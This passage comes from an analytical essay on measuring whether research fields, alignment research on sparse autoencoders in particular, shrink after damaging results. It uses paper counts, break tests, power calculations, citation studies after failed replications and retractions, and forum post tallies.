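Comparing each month's paper count with the count for the same month a year earlier removes much of the seasonal pattern caused by deadlines, as does a statistical model with a separate term for each calendar month. Dividing the topic's count by the wider field's count also helps if the topic's authors follow the same deadlines as everyone else, which is doubtful for groups that publish mainly on forums.

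### Testing for a break

Suppose that papers arrive independently at a steady average rate λ. The number in a month then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. With *yᵢ* papers in month *i*, the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a given rate explains the data, is

ℓ(λ) = Σ (yᵢ ln λ − λ − ln yᵢ!).

The rate that fits best is simply the average of the monthly counts. To test for a break at date *T*, the analyst fits one average, *m*₁, to the months before *T* and another, *m*₂, to the months after. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the total numbers of papers in the two periods, and *m* the average for the whole series. Twice the gain in log-likelihood from allowing a break is

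G(T) = 2[S₁ ln(m₁/m) + S₂ ln(m₂/m)].

To test shares, the analyst replaces each average with the topic's papers divided by the field's papers over the same months.

If a topic produced 480 papers in the two years before an event and 413 in the two years after, its rate fell from 20 papers a month to 17.2, and *G* is 5.0. If the analyst fixed *T* beforehand, the threshold at the 5% level (the value that chance alone would exceed one time in twenty) is 3.84, so the fall counts as a break. If the analyst instead tried every month and kept the one with the largest *G*, a large value is much more likely to arise by chance, and the threshold rises to between 8 and 9. The same fall would then probably fail the test, which is another reason to choose the event date before looking at the series.

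Searching for a date is also imprecise when the change is small. A standard approximation gives a margin of about two years either side of the estimated break for a fall of 14%, compared with about two months for a fall of 50%.

When the event date is known, an interrupted time series is usually more informative, because it allows for a trend that was already under way. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give a step-by-step guide. A version for monthly papers is

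ln E(yₜ) = ln Nₜ + β₀ + β₁t + β₂Xₜ + β₃(t − T)Xₜ.

Here E(*yₜ*) is the expected number of topic papers in month *t*, and *Nₜ* is the number in the wider field, so the model in effect describes the share. *Xₜ* is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The old trend is β₁, and continuing it past *T* gives the counterfactual. The level term, β₂, is the sudden change at the event: a value of −0.15 means a drop of 14%, since e^(−0.15) is about 0.86. The slope term, β₃, is the change in the trend, and a value of −0.02 means that the share falls a further 2% or so below its old course each month. (The basic equation in the guide multiplies *Xₜ* by the time since the start of the study. Counting from *T* makes β₂ the drop at the event itself.)

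Their worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places in January 2005. In 59 months of data, hospital admissions for acute coronary events were about 11% lower than expected after the ban. Adjusting for the seasons barely changed the estimate. The uncertainty grew a little once they allowed for over-dispersion, which is the tendency of real counts to vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. Paper counts are probably over-dispersed too, since one group may post five related papers in a week. If the variance is twice the mean, the analyst needs twice as many months to detect the same change.

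Lopez Bernal and colleagues insist on choosing the shape of the expected effect in advance, based on what is already known about how it would arise. Choosing the shape that best fits the data makes it too easy to find an effect in random fluctuations. Given the project lengths above, *Xₜ* for paper counts should stay at 0 for the first three months after the event, rise evenly to 1 over the next nine and remain there, rather than change suddenly at the event date. The model should have no separate slope term.

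It can also help to search for the date of the shift. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* analyzes monthly counts with both a regression that uses a known date and a joinpoint regression, which searches for the dates when the trend changes. If a search that ignores the event date finds a break at the time expected from the publication delay, the case for a response is stronger. Showing what caused the break still requires a comparison with similar topics.

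Burst detection, as described in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002), treats a topic as switching between a normal state and a busy one. In the version for conference papers, the topic's expected share of papers is its average over the whole series in the normal state, and *s* times that in the busy state. An algorithm finds the sequence of states that best fits the data, with a penalty for each switch into the busy state but none for switching back. The penalty keeps one year with an unusually high share from counting as a burst. Using *s* = 2 on the titles of database papers, Kleinberg found a burst for "object-oriented" that began in 1987 and ended in 1994.

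The end of a burst could date a decline, but only a severe one. With *s* = 2, a topic has to fall below about 1.4 times its long-run average share before the normal state fits better. A topic that halved from 3 times its average to 1.5 times would still be in a burst. Changes in wording also affect the results. Kleinberg's list includes bursts for "data" and "base" in the late 1970s, largely because authors still wrote "database" as two words.

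### Do declines look like rises?

An analyst who has to specify the shape of a fall in advance needs to know what earlier falls looked like, but the most detailed recent evidence is about rises. *Topical Phase Transitions* argues that many AI topics stay marginal for years and then surge at several conferences within one to three years. The number of papers with keywords containing "language model" rose from 944 in 2023 to 3,720 in 2025. By contrast, reinforcement learning grew steadily, from about 138 papers in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025.

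The paper also tests whether such surges give early warning. A topic meets its criteria if it is new, has grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years, appears at three or more of the five conferences, and has between 5 and 300 papers a year. The test applied these criteria to 223 topics as they stood in 2022, then checked which at least tripled their paper count in some year from 2023 to 2025. Thirty did, a base rate of 13.5%. Seventy-one topics met the criteria, and 19 of them tripled, so precision (the fraction of warnings that were right) was 27% and recall (the fraction of surges that had a warning) was 63%.

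That is about twice as good as picking topics at random, but there are reasons to discount it. The thresholds use only data up to 2021, but the five past cases that motivated the criteria include 3D Gaussian splatting, a way of representing scenes that emerged in 2024, so knowledge of the test period may have influenced the choice of criteria. Tripling a topic's paper count is also modest when the whole field grows 2.3-fold, since by 2025 it meant an increase of only about 30% in share. And the list sometimes treats singular and plural forms, such as "diffusion model" and "diffusion models", as separate topics, so one surge may count as two successes.

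There is no equivalent test for declines, and the few declines that the paper mentions look like cases of one method replacing another. Neural radiance fields, another way of representing scenes, peaked at 31 papers in 2023 at the computer vision conference CVPR, then declined as 3D Gaussian splatting grew to about 38 papers in 2025. Researchers had a better method to move to, which may not be true after a damaging result. Mechanistic interpretability rose from 27 papers in 2024 to 100 in 2025, the year Google DeepMind's team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The count for the broader topic doesn't show whether work on that one method declined.

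Singh and colleagues offer better evidence on the shape of declines, though over much longer periods. They fitted a curve called a Gumbel distribution to the yearly shares of 72 fields on arXiv, and it described 66 of them acceptably. With α as the year of the peak and β as a measure of the curve's width, a field's share is proportional to

exp(−z − e^(−z)), where z = (t − α)/β.

This curve falls more slowly than it rises. Rising from half the peak to the peak takes 0.99β, and falling back to half takes 1.46β, about one and a half times as long. Falling from the peak to a tenth of its height takes twice as long as rising from a tenth to the peak.

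These were whole subject areas, such as combinatorics and materials science, and most of them presumably faded without any damaging result. The selection also left out fields with less than ten years of activity, more than one peak, or a peak within three years of either end of the data. An alignment research agenda could easily be excluded on all three grounds. Still, it seems safer to expect a slow decline, because a topic can grow as fast as newcomers arrive from anywhere but shrinks only as existing projects finish and people find other work.

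### How small a fall can be detected?

Take the most favourable case, in which the event date is known, the series was flat before it, and the whole fall happens at once. Let *a* and *b* be the average monthly counts before and after. With *n* months on each side, the difference between the two averages has a variance of (a + b)/n. To have an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting the fall at the 5% level, the analyst needs

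n ≈ 7.85 × (a + b)/(a − b)²

months on each side. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

At 20 papers a month, a fall of 14% is 2.8 papers a month. The formula gives 7.85 × 37.2/7.84, or about 37 months on each side, which is more than six years of data in total. Other cases look like this:

| Papers a month before the event | Months needed on each side for a 14% fall | For a 25% fall | For a 50% fall |
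|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 149 | 44 | 9 |
| 20 | 37 | 11 | 2 |
| 100 | 7 | 2 | under 1 |

The Italian study could detect a fall of 11% because it had between 600 and 1,100 admissions a month. At 800 a month, the formula requires less than two months of data on each side of the change. For a topic with 20 papers a month, detecting a fall of the same size would require about five years of data on each side.

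Most alignment topics are nearer the top of the table. The five-conference data for 2025 include 100 mechanistic interpretability papers, or about eight a month, and any single method within that area has fewer. Including preprints would raise these counts, but probably not a hundredfold.

If the analyst has to estimate the earlier trend from the data instead of assuming it was flat, the number of months needed roughly quadruples, from 37 to nearly 150, because a gradual trend and a sudden drop are hard to tell apart in a short series. No current alignment topic has a useful history that long, and the field of twelve years ago would be a poor guide to its present course anyway. Because of publication delay, the fall in paper counts can also take up to another year to complete.

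Paper counts can show that a small topic has collapsed, but not that it has shrunk slightly. Unchanged counts also don't establish that the field ignored a damaging result. If a topic had 240 papers in the year before the result and 240 in the year after, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 16% to a rise of 20%.

One way around this is to study several damaging results together. Suppose an analyst combined the paper counts for ten unrelated topics, each with 20 papers a month, and aligned them by the date of each topic's damaging result. An average fall of 14% would be detectable with about four months of data on each side, once the publication delay had passed. This would require ten damaging results with clear dates, and nobody seems to have compiled such a list for alignment research.

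## Do citations fall after a finding fails?

A single alignment topic usually produces too few papers for monthly counts to show a modest decline. Citations are much more plentiful, and each one points to a particular earlier work. In *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015) examined 15,731 immunology articles containing 762,355 citations, or about 48 per article.

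Studies of citations to failed findings in psychology, economics and biomedicine partly conflict. Estimates of how much citations to a paper fall after a failed replication range from no detectable drop to about 14%. After a retraction (the formal withdrawal of a paper), citations fall by about two-thirds.

### What a citation records

*A simulation-based analysis of the impact of rhetorical citations in science* describes the view that many citations are rhetorical, meaning that authors choose them to persuade readers and reviewers, whether or not the cited work influenced them. On this view, a citation isn't necessarily a sign that the new work depends on the old.

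A researcher might cite an early paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because she trained an SAE using its recipe, because her introduction lists methods people have tried, or because she found that a linear probe did better. Each adds one to the paper's citation count. A damaging result should make citations for the recipe rarer and critical citations more common. Citations in introductions may hardly change, since keeping a familiar reference takes no effort.

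Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which suggested a link between childhood vaccines and autism, is an extreme case. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* classified 1,153 works that cite it and found that 838 (72.7%) were negative and only 94 (8.2%) affirmed its claims. Wakefield's paper is on Retraction Watch's *Top 10 most highly cited retracted papers*, so a citation count alone would make it look like one of the more influential papers in medicine.

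Citations also lag behind events, because they appear only when the citing paper is published. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) excluded the year of each replication from their before-and-after comparison in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, because authors whose papers were already on their way to publication could hardly have taken the replication into account.

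A falling citation count can also be misleading. Most papers are eventually cited less often, and authors may switch to citing a newer version of the same method. An early SAE paper could lose most of its citations to a later SAE paper while work on SAEs continued to grow.

### Sorting citations by stance

Separating support from criticism requires reading the sentence in which each citation appears. Catalini and colleagues had immunology researchers label 15,000 such sentences. The researchers marked a citation as negative if it pointed to a failure to replicate, a disagreement or an inconsistency with earlier results, and as "objective" otherwise. A simple statistical classifier, trained on these examples, labelled the rest.

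It marked 18,304 citations as negative, or 2.4%, and 7.1% of the 146,891 cited papers received at least one. But the "objective" class mixes citations that build on a paper with those that only mention it, so these data can't show whether people stopped building on a paper.

The share of negative citations also depends on how "negative" is defined. Catalini and colleagues included sentences reporting that new findings differed from an earlier group's. *Selective and deceptive citation in the construction of dueling consensuses*, a study of research on masks and COVID-19, counted a citation as negative only if the citing authors in effect asked readers to disregard some of the cited paper's conclusions. Conflicting findings alone did not qualify. Under that rule the immunology figure would presumably be well below 2.4%.

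Papers were most likely to receive their first negative citation within a few years of publication, and those that received one were more prominent than average. Critics tended to work in the same discipline as the people they criticised and to share co-authors with them, but were less likely to work within 150 miles of them. Catalini and colleagues suggest that close colleagues are best able to notice problems, but that criticising someone who works nearby in print may have social consequences for the critic.

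Compared with all other papers, the criticised papers were cited markedly less after their first negative citation. But they had started out more prominent and so had more citations to lose. The study therefore paired 7,741 of them with uncriticised papers of the same age that had similar earlier citations. Citations to the two groups then followed similar paths, and a small gap appeared only eight or more years after the first negative citation. This is weak evidence about damaging results, because many of the negative citations were single sentences noting a discrepancy. A paper devoted to showing that a finding fails should have more effect.

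### After a failed replication

Much of the evidence comes from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which in 2015 published attempts to repeat about 100 studies from leading psychology journals. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed citations to 98 of the original articles, all published in 2008. Failed replications reduced citations by 5% to 9% on average compared with successful ones, a drop von Hippel could not distinguish from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, used 95 replications from the same project and also found little evidence that citations adjusted.

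Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, combined 41 of those psychology papers with 18 from economics and 21 from the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that had replicated averaged 153 fewer citations than those that had not, or about 16 fewer a year. The paper's phrase "cited 153 times less" means a difference of 153 citations, not a ratio. The gap existed before the replication projects published their results and did not change significantly afterwards.

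They also read the later papers that cited the failed findings. Only 12% acknowledged the failure or mentioned contrary evidence. The figure was 15% for the *Nature* and *Science* papers, 12% for psychology and 9% for economics.

The largest study found a clearer response. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, collected 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate, some in large projects and others in separate articles. They modelled how citations to these papers normally rise and fall with age, then tested whether that pattern changed after the failed replication came out. Average predicted citations fell from 24.09 to 20.82 a year, or 14%. The estimate covers the first 14 years after the original paper was published.

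Citations fall further with time, which the 14% average does not show. In the main model, they drop by about 14% at the failure and by roughly another 9% each year after that, for a total of around 40% after four years. A version using raw counts instead of logarithms gives an initial drop of about 6% and a total of 27% after four years. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a 14% average unless it includes years before the failure. The growing decline appeared in all of the alternative models, but the initial drop disappeared in one of them, so the evidence is stronger for a gradual response than for a sudden one. The decline was still growing when the data ended, so nobody can calculate a half-adjustment time from it.

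Hardwicke and colleagues looked more closely at four famous studies. Each had been repeated in a project spanning many laboratories, with a sample 23 to 211 times larger than the original. Two people classed each citation as favourable, equivocal, unfavourable or unclassifiable.

A 1988 study of facial feedback, the idea that facial expressions influence feelings, was cited 56 times in 2015 but 41 times in 2019, although citations to other articles from the same journal and year kept rising. Its share of favourable citations fell from 88% before the replication to 78% afterwards. A 1998 study of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control temporarily exhausts it, was cited 191 times in 2015 and 199 times in 2019, and its favourable share barely changed (79% to 77%).

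Across all the cases, 60 articles cited an original study favourably while also citing the replication that contradicted it. Of these, 31 defended the original, usually on the grounds that the two studies had used different methods. But most articles that cited an original did not mention the replication. Among those citing the 1998 paper, only about a fifth did.

### Why the estimates differ

The results are closer than the headlines suggest. In the data from Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, papers that failed to replicate lost an estimated 1.2 citations a year relative to papers that replicated, with a standard error of 0.94 and a 95% interval from a gain of 0.6 to a loss of 3.1. Clark and colleagues found a fall of 3.3 citations a year, just outside that interval. In percentage terms, their fall was 14%, and von Hippel's was 5% to 9%. A true fall of around 10% in the first few years would not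 much surprise any of these researchers, and samples of 80 or 98 papers could easily miss it.

Part of the remaining difference comes from what the studies compared failed papers with. Clark and colleagues compared each failed paper's citations with its own earlier citations, while the other two studies compared failed papers with papers that had replicated. Anything that lowered citations to all the papers, such as growing suspicion of older psychology experiments, could look like an effect of failure in the first design but would cancel out in the second.

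In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's tables, for example, after the replication projects reported, papers that failed to replicate received about nine fewer citations a year than the model's trend would suggest, but papers that replicated received about eight fewer. Without the papers that replicated for comparison, most of that drop might have been mistaken for a penalty for failing. The example exaggerates this danger because the model used a straight-line trend, which citations to ageing papers could not keep following. Clark and colleagues used a flexible curve, but they acknowledge that related research or general criticism of old methods could still have caused the decline they found.

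The studies also followed citations for different lengths of time. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had one full year of citations after the *Nature* and *Science* replications, three after the economics ones and four after the psychology ones. If the penalty grows every year, a short follow-up will find only a small one.

The replications may also have differed in visibility. A project that repeats 100 studies draws attention mostly to its overall success rate, so someone who cites one of the originals may not know it was included. A separate article about one failed finding is easier to connect with that finding. Clark and colleagues had both kinds of replication in their sample but did not compare them. Search engines may add to the problem. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Methods* feature on von Hippel's work, they favour papers that already have many citations, so a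 new replication appears far below the study it contradicts.

Finally, experts had partly expected the failures. Before each replication that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy studied, experts bet on the result in a prediction market, and their bets were fairly accurate. A failed replication would give people who already doubted a finding little reason to change what they cited. Yet the papers that experts doubted had more citations than the ones they trusted. Private doubt can therefore exist for years without lowering a citation count, so citations are a poor way to detect the early change of mind that Neel Nanda described about SAEs.

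### After a retraction

Retraction has a much larger effect. Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012), in *Governing knowledge in the scientific community*, studied biomedical articles retracted between 1972 and 2006. The Scholarly Kitchen (2012) reports that across 677 retractions, yearly citations fell by 65% relative to comparable articles, with the fall growing from 50% in the first year to 72% by the tenth. If 72% is close to the eventual change, the half-adjustment time was less than a year.

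To get this result, Furman and colleagues compared each retracted article with the articles printed just before and just after it in the same journal. These controls are the same age and had similar readers, so their citations suggest how often the retracted article would have been cited without the retraction.

Suppose a paper gets 20 citations a year before its retraction and 8 a year afterwards, while its neighbour goes from 10 to 8. The neighbour lost a fifth through ordinary ageing, so the retracted paper should have had about 16 and got half that. Retracted papers start with more citations than their neighbours, so comparing only the later counts can hide a large loss. Here the comparison would be 8 against 8, which would suggest that retraction had no effect. This mistake seems to have happened in practice. A study by Neale and colleagues had found no significant decline, and in the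 comments on The Scholarly Kitchen a co-author of the 2012 study attributed the disagreement to the use of total citations after retraction.

People who cite retracted work rarely mention that it was retracted. In the same discussion, Phil Davis, who wrote the article, quoted research by Budd and colleagues in which only 8 of 144 citing articles acknowledged the retraction. Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, examined 238 documents citing retracted articles and judged that the vast majority cited them positively. They deliberately chose retracted articles that were still receiving more than ten citations over 15 months, so their sample excluded papers that people had stopped citing.

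Retraction can also affect other people's work on the same subject, which is closer to the question of whether a field moves. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, started with 1,104 retracted biomedical articles. They used a similarity tool in PubMed, the medical database, to find about 60,000 earlier articles on the same narrow topics by entirely different authors. The controls were about 110,000 neighbouring articles from the same journal issues. In simplified form, their model is

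E(citations to article *j* in year *t*) = exp(β₀ + β₁ × Relatedⱼ × Afterₜ + age + year + γⱼ).

Relatedⱼ is 1 for articles on the retracted paper's topic and 0 for controls, and Afterₜ becomes 1 the year after the retraction. The term γⱼ accounts for each article's usual level of citations, and the age and year terms account for ordinary ageing and changes that affect all articles. The coefficient β₁ measures the additional change in citations to related articles. It was about −0.059, a fall of 5.7%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the retractions, which makes the comparison more believable. The decline grew over time, with no sign of recovery.

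A 5.7% loss is small for one article, but it affects many articles. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that the average field lost 75 citations in total. Fewer new articles appeared in the affected fields than in control fields, and funding from the US National Institutes of Health fell even more sharply. Those changes suggest that the fields lost some research effort as well as citations.

The reason for the retraction made a large difference:

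| What the retraction implied | Citations to the retracted article | Citations to related articles |
|---|---|---|
| The findings still stood, for example because a publisher had printed the article twice | −38% | No significant change |
| The findings were in doubt, for example because nobody could replicate them | −66% | −8.7% |
| The findings were invalid, because of fraud or a fatal mistake | −73% | −6.2% |

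The differences between the losses in the first column are not statistically significant, but the order makes sense. The middle row is the most useful for comparison with psychology. Cases in this group typically involve a failure to replicate, yet the article lost 66% of its citations, several times the loss that Clark and colleagues found after failed replications in general. A formal notice from the journal probably explains part of the difference. The evidence was presumably also stronger in cases where authors or editors agreed to withdraw the paper.

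Among retractions for invalid findings, fraud accounted for nearly all the decline in citations to related articles. Citations to articles related to a fraudulent paper fell by 7.8%, while citations to those related to an honest mistake did not fall on average. The decline may reflect researchers' fear for their reputations more than what they learned about the subject. Scientists in industry, who presumably worry less about academic status, reacted much less than academics did. Azoulay and colleagues treat this as suggestive evidence that reputation explains part of the decline.

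They also found signs that attention shifted within a field. Articles that cited a retracted paper and built directly on it lost 14.8% of their citations. Older articles that the retracted paper cited gained 6.1%, possibly because researchers went back to the last sound work and started again from there. The loss was larger in fields that had recently been growing quickly (14.4%, against 3.4% elsewhere).

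### Would citations to alignment work respond?

Most damaging results in alignment don't give anyone a reason to retract a paper. If a linear probe beats an SAE at detecting harmful requests, the earlier papers that trained SAEs and described their features may still be accurate. They are now less promising to build on, but journals and preprint servers have no way to mark that. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* gives reasons to expect a weaker response to failed replications than to retractions, and they apply here too. Failed replications are common, often arrive after a research programme has formed and leave people arguing about what counts as failure, whereas retractions are rare, tend to come soon after publication and send a fairly clear signal.

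A method that fails without any fraud should also cause little of the reputational damage that Azoulay and colleagues found after fraud. But a loss to a simple baseline can count against every paper that uses the method, while an honest mistake in a biomedical paper may cast doubt only on that paper. The biomedical figures could therefore be too high or too low for alignment.

A small community might react more strongly than psychology did. Hardwicke and colleagues included a second, more specialised ego depletion study from 2014, which had only 36 citations by the end of 2019. More than 88% of the articles that cited it after the replication also cited the replication, compared with about a fifth for the famous 1998 paper. The replication used the 2014 study's procedure, so anyone working with that procedure was likely to know about the replication. SAE specialists are probably similar to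 these researchers. But most of the growth in AI safety papers has come from outside the dedicated safety organisations, and a newcomer who mentions SAEs in an introduction may behave more like the people who cite the 1998 paper.

It may also matter who reports the failure. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) describes three experiments in which belief in a finding fell sharply when its original authors accepted that new evidence had invalidated it. The Google DeepMind team that reported disappointing results had worked on SAEs itself, which should have made the results more persuasive. Reporting the results itself may also have protected the team from losing citations. Clancy describes research on retractions in which authors who reported their own problem had no detectable loss of citations to their other work, while authors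 lost about 10% after a few years if someone else reported the problem.

Von Hippel (2023), in *When Does Science Self-Correct?*, argues that fields correct themselves faster when their results have practical uses and their experiments are tightly controlled. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had achieved cold fusion, a potentially enormous energy source. Within six months several laboratories had failed to reproduce it, and most of the field moved on. Alignment has some of the same advantages, since researchers can often run two methods on the same model and compare their scores. But the argument rests on a few striking cases, and one of von Hippel's own examples counts against it. In the 1920s the chemist Fritz Haber spent years trying to extract gold from seawater on the basis of published estimates, one of them from 1878. When he went to sea, he found that the concentration was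 more than 10,000 times lower than expected.

There is little direct evidence from machine learning. In *Did AI get more negative recently?*, Beese, Altunbaş and colleagues (2022) had people rate the titles and abstracts of 1,550 papers in machine learning and language processing, from −1 for strong criticism of existing work to +1 for work that extends it. They then trained a model to rate more than 41,000 papers. Papers rated −0.3 or lower received more citations than the average paper from the same year. The evidence for this is modest (a p-value of 3%), and critical papers may be cited more because they tend to criticise famous work. The result suggests that critical papers in machine learning get noticed, unlike most of the psychology replications, but it doesn't show what happened to the work they criticised.

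Biomedicine may be different again. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* found that studies reporting a harmful effect of the chemical, which is used in plastics, were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as studies that did not.

An analyst could adapt the matched-control design to measure the response to the SAE results. The analyst would match each SAE paper from before spring 2025 with a paper on another interpretability method that was posted in the same month and had a similar number of early citations. A language model could then classify the sentences that cite either paper, separating use of the method from background mentions and criticism. As with paper counts, the analyst would date each citation by the citing paper's first preprint version. Following Azoulay and colleagues, the analyst could also check whether older work on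 linear probes gained citations.

The partner papers are essential because the field grows so fast. If citations doubled between 2024 and 2025, as the number of safety papers at the main conferences roughly did, an SAE paper that received 14% fewer citations than expected would still have received about 70% more than the year before.

Sample size could also be a problem. Clark and colleagues calculated that they needed about 100 papers for an 80% chance of detecting the initial drop, and about 30 for the growing decline. The papers they studied had failed at many different times, so a single unrelated event was unlikely to explain the pattern. But SAE papers all faced roughly the same bad results in 2024 and 2025, so anything else that changed interpretability research then would have affected them together.

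## What can forum posts show that papers cannot?

Forum posts usually record a change of plan sooner than papers or citations do. LessWrong is a public discussion site with a great deal of writing about AI. The Alignment Forum is a more selective companion site, and everything on it also appears on LessWrong. Each post shows the minute it was published. For example, the Google DeepMind team posted its negative results on sparse autoencoders at 19:07 UTC on 26 March 2025, according to LessWrong's tag page *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*.

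Researchers also post before their work is finished. The oldest post under the tag is an interim report from December 2022, nine months before the post for the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*. Other posts include a project proposal and a report titled *Negative Results on Group SAEs*. Work like this often never becomes a paper. Teams almost never write a paper about their decision to drop a method, but Google DeepMind's team announced in the title of a post that it was deprioritising SAEs.

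Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that the newest safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts. They therefore added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to their earlier collection of 383 papers. These additions and a later cut-off date (July 2025) brought the total to 1,780. But they added preprints and not forum posts, so the collection would still miss a post announcing a change of strategy.

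### A decline that never happened

In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) analysed Alignment Forum posts together with arXiv preprints. Their forum summary, *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, reports rapid growth in posts up to 2022 but an apparent fall in preprints over the preceding few years. The researchers suspected that the fall came from gaps in their data. They had started from a bibliography compiled in early 2020 and added later papers cautiously by hand, so many recent ones were missing.

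To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the other papers that alignment researchers cite. They ran it on preprints in the server's AI section and added those that scored above 75%. With these papers included, the series grew rapidly instead of falling. Anyone who had compared the original series with a damaging result from around 2020 could have mistaken the fall for a convincing response to that result.

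Kirchner and colleagues also grouped the posts and papers by title and abstract into five clusters, which they labelled agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment (including language models), AI governance and value alignment. Most of the alignment foundations work was on the Alignment Forum, and a few people had written a large part of it. Across the dataset, six researchers had more than 60 articles each. If one of them changed jobs and stopped posting, a small topic might seem to collapse.

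Some biases remain. Posts and papers have different formats, which affects the clustering, and researchers may avoid writing about subjects they consider dangerous to publicise. Counting articles also favours questions that are easy to write about.

Five clusters are too few to isolate a single method, and the data end before most of the work on SAEs. A more recent project by Matt Brooks covers the EA Forum, a related site for the effective altruism community, and divides its posts into 2, 5, 12, 30 or 60 clusters. A narrow method might get its own cluster only at the 60-cluster setting. No published text analysis of the alignment forums seems to have measured a response to a damaging result.

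### The yearly review of research agendas

Arb Research's yearly survey, the Shallow Review, is the fullest attempt to sort posts and papers into research agendas. For the 2025 edition, as *Methodology* describes, its compilers collected:

- all Alignment Forum posts, and all LessWrong posts under "AI"
- preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract
- all papers by about 120 safety researchers
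- links from several people's reading lists, conference pages and a year of Twitter

This produced about 3,300 candidate links. A language model made a cautious first selection and suggested a category for each link. The compilers then went through what remained by hand, reclassified it and added more links, ending with about 800. (The same page elsewhere gives more than 2,000 candidates and about 700 kept, perhaps from an earlier stage.)

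The review had about 200 links in 2023 and 300 in 2024. Its compilers say that they looked harder in 2025 and that the field had grown by around 20% a year. That growth alone would have raised 200 links to only about 290 in two years, so most of the increase probably came from the harder search. They also spent about two hours on each entry in 2025, up from about one hour for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024). A topic that went from 20 links in 2023 to 40 in 2025 would have doubled its count but halved its share of the review, and neither change would be strong evidence of what researchers did.

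The categories changed too. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the 2023 edition, listed each piece of work once, whereas the 2025 edition could list it in several places and added sections such as character training and representation geometry. A proper time series would require rerunning the 2025 searches for earlier years, sorting all the results under one scheme and using the date of each post or paper. This is feasible because the compilers have published their code and candidate links, but it would be a lot of work.

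The review's list of inactive agendas is unusual because few records show when a line of research has ended. The compilers put agendas with no public output that year at the bottom of the review, and those known to be inactive in a section called the Graveyard. For most of these agendas, they asked people involved whether the review had missed anything. But an agenda enters the Graveyard only once nearly everyone has stopped working on it, and a yearly list dates the end to within a year at best. Sparse coding, with 44 outputs in 2025, could have lost half its researchers without coming close to being listed there.

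An agenda's absence from the review is much weaker evidence that work on it has stopped. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a researcher pointed out that the new edition had left out their agenda, which the previous one had included. They were still working on it, and one of the review's compilers put it back.

### Counting posts about sparse autoencoders

A new series is easier to build for a single method. The SAE tag had 177 dated posts in late April 2026, enough for a rough count by quarter. A post's points are the sum of readers' votes for and against it.

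| Quarter | Posts | Posts with at least 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 4 | 2 |
| Q3 2023 | 6 | 6 |
| Q4 2023 | 9 | 7 |
| Q1 2024 | 18 | 15 |
| Q2 2024 | 24 | 15 |
| Q3 2024 | 39 | 25 |
| Q4 2024 | 24 | 10 |
| Q1 2025 | 18 | 6 |
| Q2 2025 | 12 | 5 |
| Q3 2025 | 6 | 1 |
| Q4 2025 | 6 | 1 |
| Q1 2026 | 7 | 2 |

Posts fell from 105 in the four quarters up to March 2025 to 31 in the next four. That fall is weak evidence of an effect from Google DeepMind's negative results, because the quarterly count had already more than halved from its peak by the first quarter of 2025, and the Google DeepMind post was the last of that quarter's 18. A steady fall of a third per quarter from the peak would give 26, 17, 12, 8, 5 and 3 posts over the next six quarters. The actual numbers were 24, 18, 12, 6, 6 and 7. These counts show no sign that the decline sped up after March 2025, although with so few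 posts a modest change would not be visible.

These are raw counts, and the list needs cleaning. One post about a vision-language model appears twice under the same title, and Google DeepMind's April 2024 progress update appears as both a summary and a full version. Another post, *LLMs are likely not conscious*, has the tag but doesn't seem to belong under it.

About 25 of the 177 posts are link posts, which point to another site, often to a paper. Removing them seems sensible if the analyst is counting papers separately, but an automatic rule would also delete the Google DeepMind post, because the team published it on its own blog as well. The analyst should check whether each link post contains the research or only announces it.

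Tags are a weak basis for measuring a trend because people add them by hand, sometimes long after publication. If the people who tagged SAE posts in 2024 later lost interest, newer posts would go untagged and the decline would look steeper than it was. It is safer to search the full text of every AI post for "SAE" and "sparse autoencoder", then use the tag to find posts the search missed.

A text search will also find passing mentions. As with papers, someone has to separate posts that develop or use the method from tutorials, general commentary and criticism. This matters most just after a damaging result, because people can argue about a failure on a forum within hours. If posts that build on a method fall from 10 a quarter to 5, while 8 new posts discuss what went wrong, the total rises from 10 to 13.

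The analyst should also count distinct authors. One person wrote four of the 39 posts in the peak quarter, and an author count would include that person only once, provided that the data include every co-author.

Votes also help here, because none of those four posts had more than 17 points. A minimum score is an easy way to remove posts that few readers found useful. The threshold of 30 in the table is arbitrary, but the decline appears with or without it.

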